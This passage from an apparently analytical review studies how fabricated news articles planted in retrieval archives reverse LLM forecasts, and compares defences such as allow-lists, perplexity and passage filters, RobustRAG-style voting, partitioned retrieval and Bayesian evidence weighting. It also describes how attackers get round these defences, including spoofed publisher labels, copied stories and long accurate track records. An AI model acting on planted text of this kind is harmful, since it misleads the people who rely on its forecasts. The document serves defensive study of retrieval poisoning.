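The models had no search tool in this test, and the events were too recent to be in their training data. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the models can't tell an invented event from a real new one.

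The models called 98% of fabricated passages and 46% of genuine ones "fabricated", so that verdict has a likelihood ratio of 2.1. If 1% of passages were fabricated, the verdict would raise the probability that a passage was fabricated to only about 2%, which is hardly useful. A verdict of "genuine" is much more informative, because the models gave it to only 2% of the fabrications. When Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models identified it 94% of the time. This suggests they could rank passages by suspicion but were poor at deciding when to call one fabricated. They may also have recognised the style of machine-written text, which would not help against a false report written by a human.

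The AIA design's supervisor sometimes identified thin sourcing but rarely changed the forecast. Having it change forecasts more often might not help. When the system did its own searching, the supervisor replaced the agents' average in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those changes moved the forecast towards the fabricated article. In all 11, the supervisor's own searches had returned the article, and it became more confident because it had found the same report again.

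### Two fabricated articles that point in opposite directions

Zhang and Stadie also tested whether opposing evidence would make the models more cautious. For each of 41 stock questions, they had one fabricated article supporting a rise and another supporting a fall. In the table, article A supports the direction chosen in advance for that question, and article B supports the opposite direction. A forecast was "too small to act on" if it fell below a fixed threshold, such as 1.5% for a five-day return.

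| Articles added to the model's reading | Forecasts in A's direction | Forecasts too small to act on |
|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 68% |
| A alone | 86% | 30% |
| B alone | 9% | 26% |
| A above B | 44% | 31% |
| B above A | 35% | 26% |
| Two copies of each | 43% | 28% |
| A and a genuine article | 87% | 28% |

With no fabricated articles, about two-thirds of the forecasts were too small to act on. Either article alone cut that share to less than half. Adding the opposing article made the direction of the forecasts much less predictable, but the median forecast was still 1.9 times as large as the original. Among forecasts that had originally opposed A, 41% reversed with both articles, compared with 80% with A alone and 17% in a repeat run with nothing added.

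When both articles were present, 83% of the models' explanations mentioned that the articles conflicted, but none of the 614 explanations hedged on the direction. Forecasts were just as decisive whether or not the explanation mentioned the conflict.

GLM-5.3 Flash originally forecast that shares in the chipmaker Texas Instruments would rise 0.6% over five days. It was then given two invented reports, one of an $18.5 billion supply deal with Apple and the other of a $2.3 billion antitrust lawsuit. It forecast a rise of 4.0% when the deal was listed first and a fall of 6.5% when the lawsuit was. This was an extreme case. The article listed first gained only about 9 points on average, and the content of the articles usually mattered more than their order.

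These two reports don't contradict each other, since a company can sign a large contract and face a lawsuit on the same day. A reader who believed both should add their effects. If the deal was worth a 4% rise and the lawsuit a 2.5% fall, the net effect would be a 1.5% rise, so a forecast larger than the original would be reasonable. The experiment therefore shows how models combine opposing evidence, but we learn less from it about how they handle reports that can't both be true, such as the newsletter's and the newspaper's accounts of the airline's loan.

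The answer format may also have discouraged hedging, because the prompt required a single number and an explanation of two or three sentences. A model could not report that a large rise and a large fall were equally likely, although it could have forecast a return near zero or answered "flat". Still, no answer format justifies a forecast that changes by more than 10 points when the order of the same two articles is reversed.

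Averaging helped somewhat in the AIA design because some agents followed one article and some the other, so their forecasts partly cancelled out. Article A set the direction of 79% of the design's forecasts when it was the only article, and 53% when B was added. The share of forecasts too small to act on was 76% with neither article, 54% with A alone and 61% with both.

Zhang and Stadie also tested three fabricated articles together, making three of the five passages false. The articles contradicted the direction of original forecasts that were large enough to act on. They reversed 76% of these forecasts, the same share as one article did. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose only from 8% to 11%, so the extra false articles did not make the models' forecasts noticeably more cautious.

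### How much movement was reasonable

A high reversal rate does not prove that a forecaster overreacted. Most articles in a news archive describe real events, so a reader who can't check a report should usually give it considerable weight. The right response depends on the starting forecast and on f.

Suppose a forecaster puts the airline's chance of insolvency at 20%, then reads a report with the newsletter's usual hit rate of 90% and false-alarm rate of 2%. The forecast should rise above 50% if f is below about 0.21, so a reversal would be correct even with substantial doubt about the source. If the forecast started at 5%, f would have to be below about 0.03. Zhang and Stadie don't report how far the original market forecasts were from 50% or how far they moved, so their 74% reversal rate must include an unknown mix of reasonable and excessive updates.

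People also struggle to recognise false news. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish machine-written news from human-written news, although that is a different task from distinguishing true from false. *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, which is closer to forecasting, found no evidence that commenters on the investment site Seeking Alpha could detect fake articles, and found that the site's editors had only modest success.

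Investors act on false reports as well. *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2023) found that fraudulent articles increased trading by individual investors and raised share prices. In April 2025, a false report that President Trump might pause most tariffs caused an 8% swing in US shares in about 30 minutes, according to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025). The report apparently began when one person misinterpreted an official's comment. AI trading agents are also vulnerable. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) found that fabricated news changed 62% of the decisions of an agent built on an older model.

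Unlike traders, a system that forecasts once can't reverse its decision when a correction appears. None of these studies tested skilled forecasters, so they don't show whether superforecasters would have resisted the articles that misled the models.

The models could have avoided some errors without spotting a fabrication. For example, the rebuilt Grok system changed its forecast for Disney's share return over the five days after Friday 26 June 2026 from a 1.4% rise to a 2.4% fall after it read an invented report of a $2.5 billion fine. According to the report, the shares had already fallen sharply that Friday. Share prices usually absorb major public news quickly, so even a genuine fine would have given little reason to expect another large fall the following week. The prompt also included that day's market data, which may have allowed the model to check whether the shares had fallen at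 all.

The lack of other coverage should have been another reason for doubt, since many outlets would normally report a fine of that size against Disney within hours. If no other outlet had reported it by Monday, the system should have returned most of the way to its original forecast.

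## Screening and separating sources before the forecast

Since models treat most of the text they are given as true, builders may do better to control which articles a model receives. They can remove doubtful articles, or make several forecasts from separate sets of articles so that no single article affects them all. Both approaches have reduced the influence of fabricated news in tests, but they also tend to reduce the influence of true reports that few outlets carry.

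### Publisher allow-lists

An allow-list is a list of approved publishers, and the system discards articles from other publishers before the model reads them. Lu and Zhang approved the 2,000 most frequent of the 10,600 publishers in their archive. Without the list, five fabricated articles arguing for yes reversed 74% of opposing forecasts, but with it, five such articles from unknown websites reversed 14%, close to the noise floor of 12%. The list barely changed the Brier score on ordinary news (0.250 without it, 0.248 with it).

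The steady Brier score doesn't prove that the discarded news was worthless, because this small model forecast better with no news (0.159), so the test could easily have missed the loss of useful articles. Frequency is also a poor measure of reliability, because it favours outlets that publish a lot.

An allow-list of publishers fails if the system can't verify who published an article. In Lu and Zhang's archive, the publisher's name was only a text label on each page. When the label was false, the list gave no protection, and the articles reversed 77% of opposing forecasts. The system therefore has to verify the publisher outside the model, using more than the label.

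Commercial search tools can restrict a search to particular web domains, which are harder to fake than a name in an archive. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation sets a limit of 100 allowed domains or 100 blocked ones, and Anthropic offers a similar filter. Lu and Zhang's list is 20 times as long as that limit. Blocking bad domains is a weak substitute for searching only allowed ones, because nobody can block a website before knowing that it exists.

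Publishers can also sign their work digitally. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, keeps a list of verified publishers, each of which has proved its identity and received a certificate. Software can then check that an item came from that publisher and that nobody has altered it since. IPTC's *Media Provenance* states that the scheme does not certify that the content is true. A valid signature lowers the part of f that comes from impersonation, but not the chance that somebody has misled the publisher.

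False news can come through official-looking channels that many allow-lists would include, and Zhang and Stadie cite two cases. In 2021 the press-release service GlobeNewswire carried a false announcement that Walmart had partnered with the cryptocurrency Litecoin, whose price rose about 30% before Walmart denied the partnership. In 2015 a false takeover offer for Avon appeared in the US securities regulator's filing system, and Avon's shares rose 20%.

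Few publishers have joined the signing scheme so far. IPTC's *Certificate lists for the Verified News Publishers programme* names the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, Germany's WDR and Agence France-Presse among those involved. IPTC's certificate policy describes the entry requirements as "potentially restrictive" during the early roll-out. A forecaster that accepted only signed news today would lose nearly all local papers and trade publications.

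Those outlets are sometimes the first to report a story. Suppose the trade newsletter is the only outlet that covers the airline's lenders, with the hit rate, false-alarm rate and f = 0.1 used earlier. A forecaster that reads it gives a probability of 29% when it prints a warning and about 0.5% when it does not. A forecaster that excludes it gives 5% in both cases. Across many such airlines, excluding the newsletter raises the expected Brier score from 0.037 to 0.048. Neither fabricated-news study measured this loss of accuracy.

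A compromise would be to use unlisted articles only as leads. After finding the newsletter's story, the system could search the court register and the lender's own statements, but keep the article out of the text the model forecasts from. This would delay the response to a true scoop until another source confirmed it. The studies did not test this either.

### Relevance filters

Lu and Zhang's system with the stricter relevance filter was more accurate on ordinary news but easier to mislead. The stricter filter kept at most five articles, each rated at least 5 out of 6 for relevance, while the looser one kept at most ten, each rated at least 4.

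The filter may explain both results, though the stricter system also had a different prompt. Reading fewer articles reduced the optimism that news produced in these models, but the articles removed were mostly genuine. Suppose a search returns four false articles rated 6, two genuine ones rated 5 and eight genuine ones rated 4. Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 removes the eight articles rated 4, so the false share rises from 4 of 14 (29%) to 4 of 6 (67%).

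The effect of fabricated articles depends heavily on their share of the material a system keeps. In the looser system, five fabricated articles raised forecasts by 21 points on average, but by 39 points when they made up at least three-quarters of that material.

A relevance filter can remove off-topic news, but it fails against a false article that is more relevant than the true ones.

Asking a model to grade accuracy as well may not help. Zhang and Stadie tested five single-search systems, one of which graded each passage as correct, ambiguous or incorrect and dropped those it considered incorrect. In that system, a fabricated article still reversed 84% of the forecasts that opposed it, compared with 78% to 85% in the four systems without this step.

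### Filters that look for fabricated text

Lu and Zhang also tried to detect machine-written articles by their perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds the words in a text. Their fabricated articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for genuine news. A threshold that discarded 5% of genuine articles also discarded every fabricated one, or 92% of them when a different model measured perplexity.

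Perplexity measures how predictable the writing is, not whether the report is true. The filter fails when false text is about as unpredictable as ordinary journalism. On a less predictable set of fabricated articles, it removed only 31%, and the rest reversed 67% of opposing forecasts. The filter would probably miss most false reports written by people, and it could discard accurate reports of company results that a publisher had produced automatically.

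Zhang and Stadie also turned their test of whether models can recognise fabrications into a defence, which they call passage filtering. The forecasting model judges whether each of the five retrieved passages is fabricated, the system deletes those the model flags, and the model forecasts from the rest. In 5% of cases no passages remained, so the model had only the question.

Filtering cut the reversal rate from 74% to 23% on 100 stock questions, and from 67% to 17% on share questions from ForecastBench. The fabricated articles probably caused few of the remaining reversals, because the filter removed 99.7% of those articles, and about 20% of opposed forecasts reversed even when a system had not retrieved the article.

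The filter also discarded 34% of genuine passages and 47% of genuine articles that were new to the system, because the model can't check events that happened after its training ended.

In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) likewise criticize filters for question-answering systems for working poorly when the model knows little about the subject. That is the normal situation in forecasting, because a recent article is useful mainly for what the model doesn't already know. A filter that searched for other evidence of the event would address this lack of knowledge, but Zhang and Stadie did not test one.

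With no fabricated article present, filtering changed 27% of the model's decisions. Rerunning the unfiltered system changed 18%, so the filter accounts for roughly 9 points. But the filter tended to make forecasts smaller, while random changes can make them larger or smaller. Only 37% of the clean forecasts that had been large enough to act on stayed that large and in the same direction after filtering.

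Zhang and Stadie found no measurable loss of accuracy from discarding a third of the news, but their models predicted the direction of share prices about as well as a coin toss, so discarding news could hardly make them less accurate. For the same reason, the smaller forecasts may have been more appropriate. The loss should be clearer on questions where news helps, such as those about economic statistics.

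The filter fails on articles that are mostly genuine. It removed only 35% of real articles in which one fact had been altered, and the reversal rate was 32% with or without the filter. Altered articles had less effect than wholly invented ones. An honest misprint, such as $4 million for $40 million, would also get past the filter.

### Forecasting from each article separately

A system can limit how much any one article affects its output without deciding which articles are false. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, called RobustRAG.

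1. Retrieve k passages, usually ten, and divide them into separate groups of a fixed size. The default is one passage per group.
2. Have the model answer the question from each group alone, and drop the groups from which it answers "I don't know".
3. Combine the answers. For multiple-choice questions, take a majority vote. For written answers, count how many answers contain each keyword, keep the common keywords, and have the model write a final answer from those.

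False articles cannot change the result of the vote if the winner's lead among the sound articles is larger than the number of false ones. Suppose ten articles each lead to a yes or no on whether the airline will file, and at most one is false. If the nine sound articles split six to three for no, the false one can add only one vote to yes, so the answer stays no whatever that article contains. If they split five to four, the false article could produce a tie.

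Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer on 69–71% of multiple-choice questions about the news when one passage in ten was bad, and on 31–38% when the same questions required a written answer. When half of the passages were bad, they could not guarantee a correct answer to any of the questions. When no passages were bad, accuracy on short questions mostly stayed about the same. Answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. The models were small and are now old.

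Larger groups let the model combine facts from several passages, but they leave fewer groups to vote. If all the passages are in one group, there is no protection. This trade-off matters because forecasting often requires combining evidence. One article may give an airline's cash balance and another the date its loan is due. A model that sees only one of them can't work out that the cash will run out first. Xiang and colleagues leave questions of this kind to future work.

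Lu and Zhang adapted the method to probabilities. Their system made one forecast from each retained article and one with no article, then took the median. A single fabricated article reversed 18% of opposing forecasts, compared with 56% in the ordinary system. The Brier score on ordinary news also improved, from 0.250 to 0.222, but was still worse than the score with no news. It improved because the system could no longer raise a forecast merely from reading many articles at once.

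With five fabricated articles, the reversal rate was 52%. The system was then combining only about seven forecasts, most of them from fabricated articles.

### Why the median needs a majority of unaffected runs

This use of the median comes from work on protecting models from bad training data. In *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) divided the training data into an odd number of separate blocks, trained one model on each, and took the median prediction. One bad item could then affect only one model. A forecasting system can likewise divide news items into separate blocks, make one forecast from each, and take the median.

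Suppose seven runs each estimate the probability that the airline becomes insolvent, and any run that reads a false report gives 90%. The table shows the worst case, in which the runs that read the report would otherwise have given the lowest forecasts.

| Runs that read the false report | All seven forecasts (%) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 6% | 6% |
| 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 90 | 7% | 19% |
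| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 90, 90 | 8% | 31% |
| 3 | 6, 7, 8, 10, 90, 90, 90 | 10% | 43% |
| 4 | 7, 8, 10, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 90% | 55% |

As long as the affected runs are a minority, the median stays within the range of the unaffected forecasts. With seven runs, a fourth affected run moves the median from 10% to 90%. Each affected run moves the mean, but never by as much. With an even number of runs, the median is the average of the middle two forecasts, so if the report affected four of eight runs, the median would be about 50%.

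If only the newsletter has the story and only one run reads it, the median forecast stays near 7% whether the story is true or fabricated. If it is true, the evidence justifies 29%.

### Partitioned retrieval

Lu and Zhang's version separates articles after a search has found them, while partitioned retrieval separates them before the search. Zhang and Stadie divided their archive into eight parts, assigning each passage by a fixed calculation on its identification number. Each of eight runs searched only its own part, and the system reported the median of the eight forecasts.

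With partitioning, the reversal rate fell from 82% to 14%. The setup of this comparison favours partitioning, because all eight runs of the unpartitioned system read the fabricated article, while only one part of the partitioned system contained it. When the systems did their own searching on ForecastBench questions, the rate was 14% with partitioning and 22% with a single ordinary search.

Partitioning discards nothing, but each run gets only an eighth of the archive. With no fabricated article present, partitioning changed 21% of decisions in one set of questions and 25% in another, compared with 9% from rerunning the ordinary eight-run system. Partitioning also cut the response to a genuine new article by about a third. The loss may be greater for a true exclusive, which is likely to be in only one part.

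Copied news causes the opposite problem. If a system assigns articles at random to eight parts, five copies of one agency report will land in about four parts on average, and the runs that read them will appear to confirm each other although they depend on the same account. When Zhang and Stadie's archive contained four articles reporting the same invented event, partitioning had a reversal rate of 38%, no better than the 33% for the ordinary eight-run system.

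Putting every copy of a story in the same part would make the runs more independent. However, the system would first have to recognise the copies, which is difficult when a newsroom has rewritten them. Grouping the copies would also make widely reported true stories less likely to affect the median.

### Keeping the articles that agree

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) looks for a consistent majority among the documents that a search returns. One model answers the question from each document alone. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with documents that the search engine ranked higher. The first model then answers from all the documents in that set together, so it can combine facts from different documents.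 RobustRAG can't do this because it answers from each document separately.

With GPT-4o-mini, an older model, this method answered 76% of questions about the news correctly when all ten documents were sound, compared with 77% for the undefended system and 71% for RobustRAG. When the top document contained planted instructions to the model, this method scored 70%, the undefended system 49% and RobustRAG 68%. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for documents with false facts.

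Their main guarantee assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are bad and that the second model rarely misjudges a contradiction. They also expect high search rankings to be hard to obtain dishonestly. Xiang and colleagues, however, do not treat rankings or timestamps as reliable, because others have shown that both can be manipulated. If Xiang and colleagues are right, preferring higher-ranked documents could sometimes favor a false one.

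Contradiction is also harder to define for forecasts. One article may lead to a forecast of 20% and another to 60% without either being wrong. A system that keeps only the largest set of consistent articles could also discard the latest news. If ten articles yesterday reported that loan talks were going well, and an article this morning reported that the banks had refused the loan, the system would discard this morning's article.

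Tan and colleagues' method compares combinations of passages instead of single ones. It converts each combination into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then finds the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the combinations. They report that when one in five passages was corrupted, the attack success rate was as low as 1%, with the method answering at an accuracy of 71%.

More than half of the combinations must be free of bad passages, which is stricter than requiring a majority of good passages. For example, ten passages form 45 pairs. If two passages are bad, 28 pairs are clean, which is enough. If three are bad, only 21 pairs are clean and the guarantee fails, even though seven of the ten passages are good.

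### Filtering and partitioning together

Zhang and Stadie combined their two defences, filtering and partitioning, by having each of the eight runs filter its five passages before forecasting. The filter removes most wholly invented articles, even when they appear in several runs, and partitioning limits the effect of an altered article that passes the filter.

In the table, the reversal rates for the first two methods come from tests that placed the fabricated article in the model's reading or in a chosen part of the archive. In the tests of the combination, the systems ran their own searches, which is why its starting rate is so much lower.

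| | Passage filter | Partitioned retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate, without → with the defence | 74% → 23% | 82% → 14% | 20% → 11% |
| Decisions changed when no article was fabricated | 27% | 21–25% | 29% |
| Decisions changed by a plain re-run | 18% | 9% | 9% |
| Genuine passages discarded | 34% | None | 39% |
| Model calls per forecast | 6 | 8 | 48 |

The combination's reversal rate was 11%, close to the 9% that Zhang and Stadie found when they ran the ordinary eight-run system twice with nothing added. The combination's rate was also 11% when four articles reported the invented event.

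The defences have large drawbacks. They changed 29% of decisions, compared with 9% for a plain re-run, so they altered about one decision in five beyond ordinary noise. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%. Each forecast required 40 calls to check passages and eight to make forecasts, compared with one call in a single-search system. A builder who already runs eight or ten agents would notice the lost news more than the extra calls.

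The combination fails when false passages survive the filter in enough runs to determine the median. In the hardest test, this was possible on 38% of questions, and the reversal rate was 18%. That test had 42 questions, so the true reversal rate could be anywhere from 8% to 29%.

Partitioned retrieval also requires control of the search index. A company can divide its own news archive, but a system that searches the open web can't divide Google's index. Such a system can still use methods that separate articles after the search, such as RobustRAG, although its runs would then share one set of search results.

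Web-searching systems might be able to separate sources earlier by using domain filters. If each of ten agents could search a different list of 100 domains, they would cover 1,000 outlets together, and a story on one website could reach only one agent. Zhang and Stadie mention separation by source as a control they did not test. To keep the agents independent, the builder would need to group outlets that reprint the same news agency's reports in one list.

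## Estimating reliability and combining evidence by explicit rules

Filters and partitions control which articles a model reads, but the model still determines how much each one counts. A builder can instead keep the articles, have the model only read them and report what it found, and weight them with a stated formula. Anyone can then see how much weight an article received and change it.

Describing the formula in a prompt doesn't seem to work. accelxr's *Automated Oracle* summarises a test in which Schoenegger, Tetlock and colleagues tried 38 prompts on four models. Prompts for Bayesian reasoning lowered accuracy in every model. A model can write text that looks like Bayesian updating without doing the calculation.

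### One likelihood for each article

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does the calculation with ordinary software. Its system starts from a question and a fixed set of evidence that a search agent has collected.

1. It sets a prior. If the question has a numerical history, such as a share price, the prior comes from that history. Otherwise the model usually estimates one before seeing any evidence.
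2. The model reads each item alone and labels how strongly it supports or opposes each possible answer. It also names the original source.
3. If several items share an original source, the system keeps one of them.
4. A fixed table turns the labels into likelihoods. "Strong support" means a probability of 0.85 that the item would appear if the answer is true and 0.15 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 5.7.
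5. The model repeats each reading, and the system moves the ratio towards 1 if the readings disagree.
6. The system combines everything by Bayes' theorem. For questions that may have several true answers, the formula for each answer is:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of (w × log likelihood ratio)

The weight w depends on the item's role, such as whether it reports a result directly or gives background.

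With w = 1, one strongly supporting article would raise the airline's chance of insolvency from 5% to 23%. Five such articles would also give 23% if they all named the same source, but 99.7% if each named a different one.

Only 157 of the 347 test tasks were forecasting questions. The rest were research questions whose answers already existed. Compared with giving the same model all the evidence in one prompt, LEAP improved the Brier score by 0.012 to 0.106 for three of five models and was level or slightly worse for the other two. These scores average over all possible answers, so they are not comparable with Brier scores for yes-or-no questions. The next table covers a sample of 60 tasks with GPT-5.4-mini.

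| Method | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt with all the evidence | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| One prompt, plus LEAP's prior | 0.251 | 0.151 |
| LEAP without a prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| LEAP without repeated readings | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| Full LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

The prior mattered most, and without it the formula did worse than the single prompt. Grouping by source nearly halved the calibration error, which suggests double counting was common even in ordinary search results. On the forecasting questions in this sample, LEAP lowered the Brier score from 0.284 to 0.214.

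Some of Chen and colleagues' examples contain conflicting evidence, though they did not test LEAP on fabricated news. In one example, which involved identifying a cathedral, two pieces of evidence moved the probability of the right answer by about 25 points in opposite directions. LEAP gave the right answer a probability of 54%, while the single prompt gave a wrong answer 85%.

The repeated readings test only whether the model interprets an item consistently, so a clearly written false article would pass easily. Source reliability has a small role in numerical forecasts, where the table lists larger assumed errors for lower-graded sources. An item from a source graded C gets about half the weight of an otherwise identical item from a source graded A.

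The grouping is also easy to evade. The system matches sources by wording, so a copied story counts as new evidence if it credits nobody or describes its source in different words, such as "a person close to the lenders".

LEAP has one check that could catch a distorted number. If the prior comes from past data, the system discards any figure more than four standard deviations from it. In a forecast of Apple's share price, this removed an analyst's target of $190, which the model had misclassified as an estimate of the next day's high. If the airline's cash had stayed near $40 million with a standard deviation of $5 million, the rule would reject a misprint of $4 million. But it would also reject the report the forecaster most needs, a true one that the cash had collapsed to $4 million.

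### When the model weighs evidence better than the formula

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found the opposite result with a similar method. Murphy's agent keeps a running summary of the evidence for and against, with a probability that the model revises after every search. For comparison, Murphy took the same search results and had a model rate from 0 to 10 how typical each would be if the event were going to happen (r₁) and if it were not (r₀). The forecast then followed from:

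log posterior odds = log prior odds + α × sum of log((r₁ + 0.5) / (r₀ + 0.5))

On 80 questions, the best version of this formula had a Brier score of 0.117. The model's own revisions scored 0.088, and the starting forecasts, which were market prices or 50%, scored 0.136.

The formula worked best with α = 0.35, which discounts every result heavily. At that value, the newsletter's ratio of 7.7 would shrink to 2.0, and the forecast would rise from 5% to only 10%. Murphy chose α on the same questions used for scoring, which favoured the formula, but it still scored worse. However, the agent had also chosen the searches, and the formula had no way to change them. Asking the model directly for a likelihood ratio worked even less well, because the ratios it gave were too large and often in the wrong direction.

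LEAP outperformed a model that read everything at once, but Murphy's formula did worse than a model that revised its estimate step by step. Explicit rules may therefore help a model that reads evidence poorly more than one that reads it well. Neither comparison included planted articles, where a cautious formula would be more useful.

### Repeated readings as measurements

*PRISM* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the model only to extract interpretable factors from news text. For the airline, a factor might be how strained its relations with the banks are. PRISM treats repeated extractions as noisy measurements of a hidden state, estimates that state by Bayesian inference, and carries the remaining uncertainty into its forecast. In a simple yes-or-no version, if each reading is right 80% of the time and four of five find that an article reports a refusal, the likelihood ratio is (0.8/0.2)³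 = 64.

That figure assumes the errors are independent, and Bara's experiment with repeated readings of one memo suggests they usually aren't. The figure also covers only what the article reports, so the 1/f ceiling still applies to whether the banks refused, even if the model reads the article perfectly.

PRISM's test data combined GDELT, a database of events extracted from world news, with conflict records from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. The system's expected calibration error was 0.058, and its ranking score was 0.821, where 0.5 is no better than chance. It can also output a set of possible outcomes instead of one probability. Sets designed to include the true outcome 90% of the time did so 90.8% of the time and contained 1.38 outcomes on average. If the only outcomes were yes and no, and no set was empty, about 38% of the sets contained both.

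Jin and colleagues were responding to the poor calibration of direct prompting, but their headline results don't include a Brier score or a figure for direct prompting. The benchmark contains ordinary news, which may include errors and contradictions, but good calibration on it doesn't show that the system would resist a planted report.

### Voting by estimated reliability

LEAP and PRISM mostly model how an article is read. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple form of truth discovery to estimate how often each source is right.

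1. The model answers a set of factual questions from each source's documents separately, or answers "I don't know".
2. Every source starts with the same weight, and a weighted vote picks the answer to each question.
3. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winners. "I don't know" doesn't count against it.
4. With N sources, one with reliability ŵ gets a new weight of Nŵ − 1. The vote and the estimates repeat until they settle.

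To answer a new question, the system checks sources from most to least reliable until it finds a few (four in the main tests) with relevant documents, then takes a weighted vote. In one example with six sources, two gave November 2018 as the return date of a television series, one gave November 2017, and three gave no answer. The two sources that gave 2018 had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, for a combined weight of 1.5. The source that gave 2017 had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.3, so the system chose November 2017, which was correct.

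The method also still worked when most of nine simulated sources were wrong 90% of the time. Such sources are easy to identify because they are wrong about nearly everything.

Hwang and colleagues tested the system on real claims by two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news, checking them against Google News. It classified 95% and 93% of the politicians' claims correctly, but only 80% of the X account's, because few other sources had covered such recent posts. It estimated the account's reliability at 0.66, when the true share of accurate posts was 0.74. Most news that matters to a forecast would have the same shortage of coverage.

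Simpler methods use a reliability score to decide which articles the model sees. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's relevance by a reliability score. A planted article with relevance 0.9 and reliability 0.5 would rank below a genuine one with relevance 0.7 and reliability 0.8. *MIRAI* (2024), a benchmark for forecasting international events, treated the number of mentions as a sign of credibility and dropped events with fewer than 50 mentions a day. That rule favours copied stories and removes most scoops.

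### Training a model to abstain

Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, train the model itself to answer "I don't know" when neither its memory nor the retrieved text supports an answer. Two small added components estimate how well each supports one. Each component divides a total of 1 between "supported" (S), "unsupported" (U) and "uncertain". The conflict score is:

κ = S(memory) × U(text) + U(memory) × S(text)

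If memory has S = 0.7 and U = 0.1, and the text has S = 0.1 and U = 0.6, then the conflict between them is κ = 0.43. During training, examples with high conflict and low uncertainty about the text get more weight.

With Llama 3.1 8B, ERA abstained on 76% of the questions it could not answer, but about half of its abstentions were on questions it should have answered. It scored 0.604 on a combined measure of answering and abstaining, compared with 0.524 for an earlier training method. Shin and colleagues also tested ERA on news events from 2010 to 2025, including articles in which they had changed key names. ERA again beat the earlier method, which abstained too often.

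This test used false news, but it didn't involve forecasts. The training labels depend on knowing whether the text contains the right answer, and no article published in October contains the answer to a question about December. A forecaster also can't answer "I don't know"; the equivalent is to return to the base rate. ERA also trains the model to trust its memory when the text is bad, which is risky because its memory of the airline may be two years old.

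### Scoring sources on resolved questions

Cross-checking can still help with claims that already have an answer, such as whether the banks refused the loan. The system would then estimate separately how strongly a refusal predicts insolvency. But agreement with other coverage is a poor test of a scoop. If ten outlets repeat the finance chief's denial, they outvote the newsletter until its report is confirmed.

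A track record based on outcomes avoids this problem, but it takes time to build. For each article, the system would store the text, publisher, original source and type of claim, plus two forecasts, one made with the article and one without it. With LEAP, the second forecast takes little extra work, because software can remove one item and recalculate. When the question resolves, the system scores both forecasts and adds the difference to the source's record.

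Suppose the newsletter's warnings correctly move forecasts from 5% to 29%. Each warning improves the expected Brier score by 0.058, but the improvement on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.22. The system would need nearly 60 independent resolved questions before the average improvement was two standard errors above zero. If questions take three months to resolve, the record is also at least three months out of date.

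Reliability estimates based on short records need to start from an average. If a typical outlet's warnings have a likelihood ratio of 3, a builder could add 20 imaginary warnings with that ratio to every outlet's record. A new outlet with two correct warnings would then get a ratio of 5.2 instead of an infinite one. The newsletter, with 20 correct warnings out of 50, would get 9.1 instead of 12.7.

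*When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (Wang, 2026) shows how easily a system can rely too heavily on results from resolved questions. The study compared ways of choosing a forecasting method, such as using historical data or a market price, for each ForecastBench question. One approach picked whichever method had scored best in 2024 on questions from the same provider, such as Wikipedia or Polymarket. On 16 later sets of questions, its average Brier score was 0.1940, worse than the 0.1841 from always using historical data. A few thresholds that the system refitted as earlier sets resolved scored 0.1839, which avoided the loss in accuracy but barely improved on always using historical data.

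A forecasting system should give an outlet with no track record the average reliability rating of new outlets, including those created to plant a story, rather than the average for established ones. Otherwise, a discredited publisher could get a better rating by starting a new outlet under another name.

A patient attacker could instead publish accurate stories until a false one would bring a large enough gain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the newsletter's owner plans to do this with the airline story. A hundred accurate minor stories would not lower that chance, because the plan requires them. So f is still at least 0.1 for the airline story, and the story can't justify a forecast above 34%. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that hackers could take over a reliable account, and recommend updating reliability estimates continuously, but this helps only after the false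 reports have been discovered.

### Shrinking a forecast that rests on one source

A simpler rule needs no record of the source. If the case for changing a forecast rests on one original account, the system keeps only part of the change:

log odds of q = log odds of b + w × (log odds of p − log odds of b)

Here b is the base rate or another anchor, p is the model's forecast, q is the published forecast and w is between 0 and 1. Suppose the base rate is 5%, the newsletter's story moves the model's forecast to 60%, and w = 0.5.

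1. Moving from 5% to 60% implies a likelihood ratio of 28.5.
2. Keeping half of the change in log odds means taking the square root of that ratio, which is 5.3.
3. The new odds are 5.3/19, or 0.28, so the published forecast is 22%.

| Forecast | Brier score if the airline survives | If it fails | Expected score if 29% is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (no rule) | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 22% (shrunk) | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
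| 5% (story ignored) | 0.003 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

The shrunk forecast has a better expected score than the original whenever the correct probability is below 41%, halfway between the two forecasts. With the newsletter's usual hit and false-alarm rates, this is the case whenever f is above about 5%.

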